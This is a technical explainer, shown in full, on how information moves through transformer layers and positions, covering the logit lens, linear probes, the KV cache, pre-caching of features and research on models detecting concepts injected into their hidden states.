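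Naim and colleagues also estimated the mutual information between each layer's hidden states and the correct answer. The estimate dropped at several layers, including some that their method removed. But removing every layer where it dropped led to very poor performance, so a drop doesn't show that a layer is harmful.

### Choosing the best layer afterwards

Comparing the last layer with whichever layer scored best unfairly favors the intermediate layers. Suppose that each of 32 layers gives the right answer half the time, and a researcher tests them all on 200 questions. If their errors were independent, the best layer would score about 57 percent on average by luck alone. Neighboring layers make similar errors, so the real bias is smaller, but it always favors the best layer. Naim and colleagues limit this bias by choosing layers on validation questions.

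Picking a different layer for each question is much worse. If a lens ranks each of the four options first at one layer or another, the correct option will rank first at some layer on every question, even if the model is guessing.

Lu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures*, gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B a list of 100 random key-value pairs and asked for the value that belonged to one key. The models often answered wrongly, but a linear probe on the last token's hidden state could identify the position of the right pair almost perfectly from about layer 13. Lu and colleagues describe this as models that "know but don't tell". They did report the best layer, which is a weakness of the study, though probably not the main one.

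The probe is nearly perfect at many of the 32 layers, so choosing the best layer can't explain its accuracy. The larger problem is that the probe only had to identify a position between 1 and 100, while the model had to copy out a long random string. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a model may locate the information and still fail to use it. In a second task with 30 documents, the probe's accuracy peaked and then fell in later layers when the relevant document was in the middle, so the document's position may have become harder to read in those layers.

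### Recognizing an answer and producing it

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) scored the same answers with a probe and with the model's own probabilities. They asked three open models about 1,700 factual questions, sampled 1,000 answers to each, and added the correct answer if it was missing. They measured how often each method scored a correct answer above a wrong one.

The probe read the hidden state after the model had processed both the question and a proposed answer. It did better than every score based on the model's output probabilities, beating the best of them by 40 percent on average, from 14 percent for Llama to 57 percent for Gemma. The researchers had chosen the probe's layer using separate questions, so the advantage doesn't come from picking whichever layer did best on the test questions. For 9 percent of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer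 above every wrong one even though the model hadn't produced it in 1,000 attempts.

One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76 percent, but the probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first.

This is strong evidence that the models contain information that their answers don't express, but it isn't evidence that late layers suppressed the right answer, because the probe read a hidden state that the model computed after seeing that answer. The model can encode that "Volvo Buses" is correct after reading it without having represented it when it produced "BMW". Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers raised average accuracy only from 21.2 to 23.7 percent, or to 32.0 percent when correct answers missing from the samples were added.

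### How to test for suppression and erasure

The effect of the explanatory document is some evidence that the injected concepts aren't erased. The model can report an injection when it has the document, so the keys and values from the first exchange must still contain information about the injection. But the document also changes what the model computes before the last few layers, as the rise from 0.61 to 1.05 bits at layer 62 shows. We therefore can't infer from the document's effect whether the last hidden state still contains the signal when the model answers no by default.

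Researchers could train a probe on last-layer states from the default prompt, with and without an injection, to test whether the last layers erase information about the injection or only change the answer. If the probe could tell new cases apart, the last layers kept the information. If it couldn't, erasure would be more plausible, although a stronger probe might still succeed.

To test whether the last layers respond to the signal, one could run the model with an injection but replace what the last three layers write with what they write in a run without one. Skipping the layers isn't enough, because that only reproduces the logit lens. If the answer is still "no" with the replacement, those layers probably push toward "no" regardless of the injection. If it changes to "yes", they normally write something specific to the injection that works against "yes". Repeating this for individual attention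 heads could locate the cause.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did not intervene on the late layers. They suggest that training on human feedback may have discouraged claims of unusual abilities, that such claims may be rare in ordinary text, or that the model may default to "no" on unfamiliar questions.

They also describe the closest existing test, in which Macar and colleagues studied a different model, Gemma 3 27B. Gemma answers "no" by default, and features that carry evidence of an injection turn off the later features that produce this answer. Removing directions associated with refusing requests raised the detection rate from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, while false positives rose from 0 to 7.3 percent. Macar and colleagues found no ability to detect injections in models before post-training, which supports the first explanation. It isn't known whether the same mechanism causes the late drop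 in Qwen.

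## What survives once the model has output a token?

An output token carries very little of what the model computed, but later positions can also read the keys and values that the model computes at every layer for earlier positions. Each layer can read only what lower layers computed at those positions, so few layers can read a result from near the top of the stack, and none can read a result from the last layer.

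### From the hidden state to a single token

A hidden state with 4,096 entries of 16 bits each can hold 65,536 bits. A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most about 17 bits (log₂ 128,000). Nearly all of this reduction happens when the software picks a token, rather than when the model turns the state into probabilities.

To see why, let h̃ be the last hidden state after normalization and w(t) the unembedding vector of token t. The logarithm of a token's probability is its logit minus a constant that is the same for all tokens. When one compares two tokens t and t′, the constant cancels:

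log p(t) − log p(t′) = (w(t) − w(t′)) · h̃

Comparing one token's probability with each of the others gives 127,999 equations for 4,096 unknowns. Someone who has the model's weights and the exact probabilities can therefore solve for the normalized state h̃, unless the differences between the unembedding vectors don't span all 4,096 dimensions. Normalization removes little besides the state's length, so the probabilities contain nearly all the information in the state.

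The output probabilities can't contain more information about the prompt than the last hidden state does, and Badger's decoders recovered little of a long prompt even from that state. Someone who sees only the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens has 19 equations to solve for the hidden state, instead of the 127,999 that the full set of probabilities gives.

If the software draws tokens at random from the model's probabilities, some of the sampled token's 17 bits come from the draw rather than the state. For GPT-2 XL, that share is roughly 4.5 bits per token, based on its loss of 3.14 nats.

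### What later positions can read

The model feeds the token back into its first layer as an embedding at the next position. All other information reaches later positions through attention. At each layer, attention reads keys and values computed from the states that enter that layer, which contain what the lower layers wrote but not what the layer itself will write. So what layer l writes at one position is available at later positions only to the layers above l.

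Suppose a three-layer model is given the prompt "(4 + 5) × 3 =" and one of its layers writes the intermediate result 9 at the closing parenthesis. The table shows which layers could read the 9 at the equals sign.

| Layer that writes the 9 | Layers that can read it at "=" |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 3 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | None |

If layer 2 writes the 9, layer 3 can fetch it and multiply it by 3, but if layer 3 writes it, the model has to work out the sum again at the equals sign. Layer 3's result could otherwise reach later positions only through the model's choice of output token. Here the user has already supplied the "×" after the parenthesis, so the model's prediction for that position goes unused.

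Under this rule, later positions can still use a result that a layer has erased. Suppose layer 20 of a larger model writes the 9 and layer 25 removes it. A probe on the last hidden state might find nothing. But at later positions, layers 21 to 25 read the states that entered those layers, which still contain the 9. No later position reads the last hidden state. For the rest of the text, whether some middle layer has a result in a usable form therefore matters much more than whether the result survives to the last layer.

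At each layer, though, attention passes on only part of a token's state. Qwen2.5-1.5B's configuration specifies hidden states with 1,536 entries, but only 256 numbers for keys and 256 for values per token at each layer. The values carry the content, so attention at one layer can copy at most 256 numbers from a token, a sixth of the size of its state. Other layers can pass on other parts.

Some models also limit how far back a layer can attend. In Gemma 3 4B, 29 of the 34 layers use sliding-window attention, which covers only recent tokens. Only the other five layers can directly access results from much earlier in the text.

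### Why the early layers can't read late results

Nostalgebraist, the pseudonymous researcher who introduced the logit lens, explains the rule in *information flow in transformers* by comparing a transformer to a computer program that runs once for each token. The program has one memory block per layer, and each block has a cell for every position. It must visit each block exactly once, in order. On each visit, it writes to its own position's cell, then reads that cell and the cells for all earlier positions.

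The first block contains little useful information because the program fills it before reading anything from other positions. In "Fido is a", the cell for "Fido" contains information about that word alone. The later blocks contain the results of much more computation, but by the time the program reads them, it has few steps left to use them.

This restriction makes training faster, though it looks wasteful when the model is generating text. By the time the model starts on a new token, it has computed every layer for the earlier tokens, yet its first layers can't look at the most thoroughly processed results. During training, the whole text is available, so the hardware can compute layer 1 at all positions at once, then layer 2, and so on. If layer 1 at the second token needed the output of layer 30 at the first, it would have to wait for the first token's whole pass to finish. A text of 1,000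 tokens would then take a 30-layer model 30,000 sequential steps instead of 30. Recurrent neural networks, an older design, had this problem, and nostalgebraist thinks avoiding it probably accounts for most of the transformer's advantage over them.

### Is the cache a memory or a shortcut?

Software usually keeps the keys and values in a KV cache so it doesn't have to compute them again for every new token. For Gemma 3 4B, the cache takes 136 KB per token, or about 1.1 million bits. The text and the weights determine every entry, so the cache adds no information that isn't already in them.

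Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, tested whether cached keys and values can be recomputed from hidden states in six models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters. They took the hidden state that enters each layer, normalized it, multiplied it by the layer's key and value matrices, and applied the rotation that marks a key's position. In layers with full attention, the results matched the cached keys and values exactly. They also had each model generate 30 tokens twice, once with a cache and once by processing the whole text again for every token. The output was the same, but generating it without the cache took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long.

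Qasim and colleagues conclude that one could store a single hidden state per token instead of the cache, which would reduce storage for Gemma from 136 KB to 5 KB per token. Their equations don't fully support this, because they compute each layer's keys and values from that layer's own state, and storing all 34 states would take 170 KB, more than the cache. From one state, a program can get the keys and values of the layers above only by running those layers again, with access to the other positions.

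They also describe the states at any one layer as a complete record of the computation. They tested this by replacing one prompt's states at a single layer with those from a second prompt, and the model then answered the second prompt. One layer's states are enough for the next token. For the token after that, the lower layers at the new position also need keys and values from the lower layers at earlier positions, which the states higher up don't supply directly.

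The finding is still useful because storing the keys and values is easy to confuse with reading them. Storing them is optional, since the software can always recompute them, but attention at a new position has to read them. Whether they are stored or recomputed, it receives the same results of earlier layers at earlier positions.

### Can a model access its own past computation?

Attention gives each new position in a transformer access to intermediate results from earlier positions. Some critics of language models argue that a model wipes its working memory after each token and has to start again with only the text, but in this simple form the claim is wrong. It is still wrong if the cache that stores these results is "only an optimization", because without the cache the model would recompute the results and attention would still use them.

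A narrower version of the claim is correct. Later positions can read only what an MLP adds to the residual stream, not the activity of the neurons inside it. If an MLP computes something that leaves no trace in its output, later positions can't access it. But neither can the next layer at the same position, so this loss has little to do with moving on to a new token. An MLP is also only a couple of steps deep, so a later position that has the right inputs can repeat the work with little compute.

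Repetition is a more serious problem when a computation has to build on its own results from token to token. Suppose that layer 10 concludes at one token that a text is probably about politics. At the next token, only layer 11 and above can read that conclusion. If layer 11 refines it, only layer 12 and above can read the refined version at the token after that. Each update moves the result up at least one layer, so a model with 32 layers can make at most 32 updates unless it writes an intermediate result into its output. A recurrent network has no such limit, since it passes its state from each step to the next, but it overwrites that state as it goes and can permanently lose an early result. Many tasks don't need such a chain of updates, because one layer can read the results from all earlier tokens at once.

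Janus, a pseudonymous writer on language models, made a more ambitious argument in 2025 for the claim that models can access their past computation. vgel.me's *Small Models Can Introspect, Too* summarizes it. Information can travel up through the layers and across the positions, in any order. To get n layers up and m positions along, it therefore has a choice of

C(m + n, n)

paths, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The number grows very quickly, so past states reach later computation by an enormous number of routes.

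The formula slightly overcounts. Attention can move information forward only once in each layer, though by any number of positions. The correct count is C(m + n − 1, m), the number of ways to divide m steps among n layers. With three layers and two positions, there are 6 paths instead of 10. With 30 layers and 100 positions, there are still about 6 × 10^28.

A count of paths shows that access is possible, but not how much information gets through. A transformer with random weights has just as many paths as a trained one. All paths also lead upward through the layers, so none carries a late layer's result back to an early one.

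Experiments give better evidence that models use this access. The model that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues studied could detect an injected concept only through cached keys and values, and with some prompts it often did. In this one case, the cache contained something that the text did not determine. In an earlier version of the experiment, published on vgel.me, the most helpful document combined Janus's argument with the abstract of a research paper. When the concept "cat" was injected, the probability that the model reported an injection was 53 percent with that document and 4 percent with meaningless filler of the same length.

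*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports that Claude models can sometimes recall their earlier internal representations. Some could use recalled intentions to tell their own output from words that the researchers had inserted in its place. The paper calls the ability highly unreliable and dependent on context. So the architecture allows a model to consult its past computation, and models at least sometimes do, but a model's account of how it reached an answer may not be based on that computation.

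### Results that arrive too late

A result computed in a late layer can be useless even if it is correct and easy to read. To name the capital of the country a city is in, a model has to identify the country before it can look up the capital. If the MLPs in layers 15 to 20 store the capitals, but the model identifies the country only at layer 25, the layers that could complete the answer have already run. At later positions, layers 26 and above can read the country, but layers 15 to 20 still can't. So although the model has both facts, it can't combine them without writing the country out.

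In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested how well a model can report on a change to its hidden states, depending on the layer where the change is made. They showed Llama 3.1 8B ten sentences, injected a concept's direction into the hidden states of one sentence at a single layer, and asked the model which sentence had received the injection. The model was right up to 88 percent of the time for injections at layer 2 and up to 76 percent at layer 3, compared with 10 percent for guessing. For injections at layers 11 to 20, it did no better than chance. The pattern was similar when the model had to say which of two sentences had received the stronger injection. Accuracy reached 83 percent for injections at layer 3 but averaged 47 percent for layers 15 to 30, where guessing would give 50 percent.

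(Asking the model simply whether it detected an injection was no use as a test. Early injections made it more likely to say yes, but they did so by the same amount when the question was whether humans can breathe underwater.)

Hahami and colleagues explain the pattern partly by the fact that an injection near the top leaves too few layers for the answer to form. In a version with five sentences and an injection at layer 2, every attention head in layer 3 attended more to the changed sentence, but the answer took many more layers to form. When read with the logit lens, it was right 28 percent of the time at layer 4, 60 percent at layer 12, and 72 percent at layer 20.

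That can't be the whole explanation, because an injection at layer 11 of the model's 32 still leaves 20 layers, and ten were enough to get well above chance after the early injection. Hahami and colleagues also found that the injected direction fades as later layers process the state, which fits the general damping that Dam and Gopalakrishnan observed. But early injections fade too, and the layer directly above an injection always receives the direction before it has faded.

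Two other causes seem likely. The heads that pass on information about a sentence may be concentrated in the lower layers, so a late injection would miss them however many layers remain. The injections were also the same size at every depth, while the residual stream usually grows, so an injection is a much smaller disturbance at layer 20 than at layer 2. Scaling each injection to the norm of the residual stream would show how much of the effect comes from timing.

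### Features computed for later tokens

Since later positions can read what the lower and middle layers computed, a model can benefit from working out things that don't help with the next token. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, asked how training produces such features. For the hidden state at a given layer and position, they divided the gradient into three parts:

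total gradient = direct + pre-cached + shared

The direct part comes from predicting the next token and passes through that state. The pre-cached part also passes through the state, but comes from predictions at later positions, which read the state through attention. The shared part affects the state without passing through it, because a transformer uses the same weights at every position. When the model learns to compute a feature that is useful at some positions, it computes that feature at other positions too.

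To find out how much pre-caching matters, Rofin and colleagues trained small models on children's stories. In some models, they blocked the gradients from each position's prediction back to the states at earlier positions. These "myopic" models could still read earlier positions, but training didn't adjust the states there to help with later predictions. Their loss was 3.29, compared with 2.53 for ordinary models, so their perplexity was more than twice as high. Probes for simple grammatical features worked about equally well in both kinds of model, so pre-caching evidently mattered for something more complex than syntax. The myopic models failed completely on a toy task that requires one attention layer to prepare information for another.

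They also studied a model trained on the moves of the board game Othello. Some squares don't affect which moves are legal next but may matter later in the game. Probes could read those squares from the hidden states, though less well than the squares that mattered immediately. For the squares with no immediate use, the direct part of the gradient had no measurable effect, while the pre-cached and shared parts both helped, with the shared part probably contributing the most.

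The access rule may explain why the gap between the two kinds of squares grew with depth. Later positions can read a middle layer, so training favors keeping results there that they will need. It doesn't favor keeping them in the last layer, because later positions can't read that layer and its output at each position is used only to predict the next token. This would help to explain why information about the next token displaces intermediate results in the last few layers of so many models. Little is lost, since later tokens rely on copies in earlier layers.

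None of this shows that models plan their sentences. A linear map can often predict both the next token and later ones from a hidden state. This could be because the model computes features specifically for later tokens, or because features that help with one token tend to help with later ones too. Wu and colleagues, who introduced the idea of pre-caching in 2024, called the second explanation "breadcrumbs".

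Rofin and colleagues tested the two explanations on Gemma 2 2B. For each feature, they compared how much removing it changed the next prediction with how much it changed later ones. They then checked which features the linear maps relied on to predict up to five tokens ahead. The maps relied less on features that mostly affected later predictions, which favors the breadcrumbs explanation. But this is only a correlation, and a linear map that predicts a nearby token wouldn't detect a broader plan, such as one for the structure of a program. The features with the most lopsided effects, whether on the next prediction or on later ones, were often related to code and other formal text.

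### Feeding late results back in

The simplest way around the access rule is for the model to write its results down. If it outputs "4 + 5 = 9" before it answers, the 9 enters at the first layer, so every layer can use it. Each token passes on only 17 bits. Writing results down also removes the limit on how long a chain of steps can be, because each written step starts again from the first layer.

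A model could instead feed its last hidden state into the first layer at the next position, without turning it into a token. This would pass on up to 65,536 bits rather than 17 and avoid the random draw. Later predictions would then depend on that hidden state, so training would push the last layer to keep results that later tokens need. But each position would have to wait for the previous one to finish, which the access rule exists to avoid. The hardware could no longer process all positions of a training text at once.

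Looped transformers avoid most of that drawback. They run the same group of layers several times at each position before producing output, which makes them equivalent to a deeper model whose layers share weights. In the example of the city and its capital, layer 25 could find the country in the first round, and layers 15 to 20 could look up the capital in the second. The rule still holds if each round counts as additional layers, so training can still process all positions in parallel. However, the computation per token grows with the number of rounds, and a result that appears only in the final round still comes too late for earlier layers to use.

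Hahami and colleagues suggest looping to give models more time to process a late signal. They cite *Loop as a Bridge* (Chen, Liu and Shao, 2026), which they say found that additional processing depth made models' reports about their internal states more accurate.
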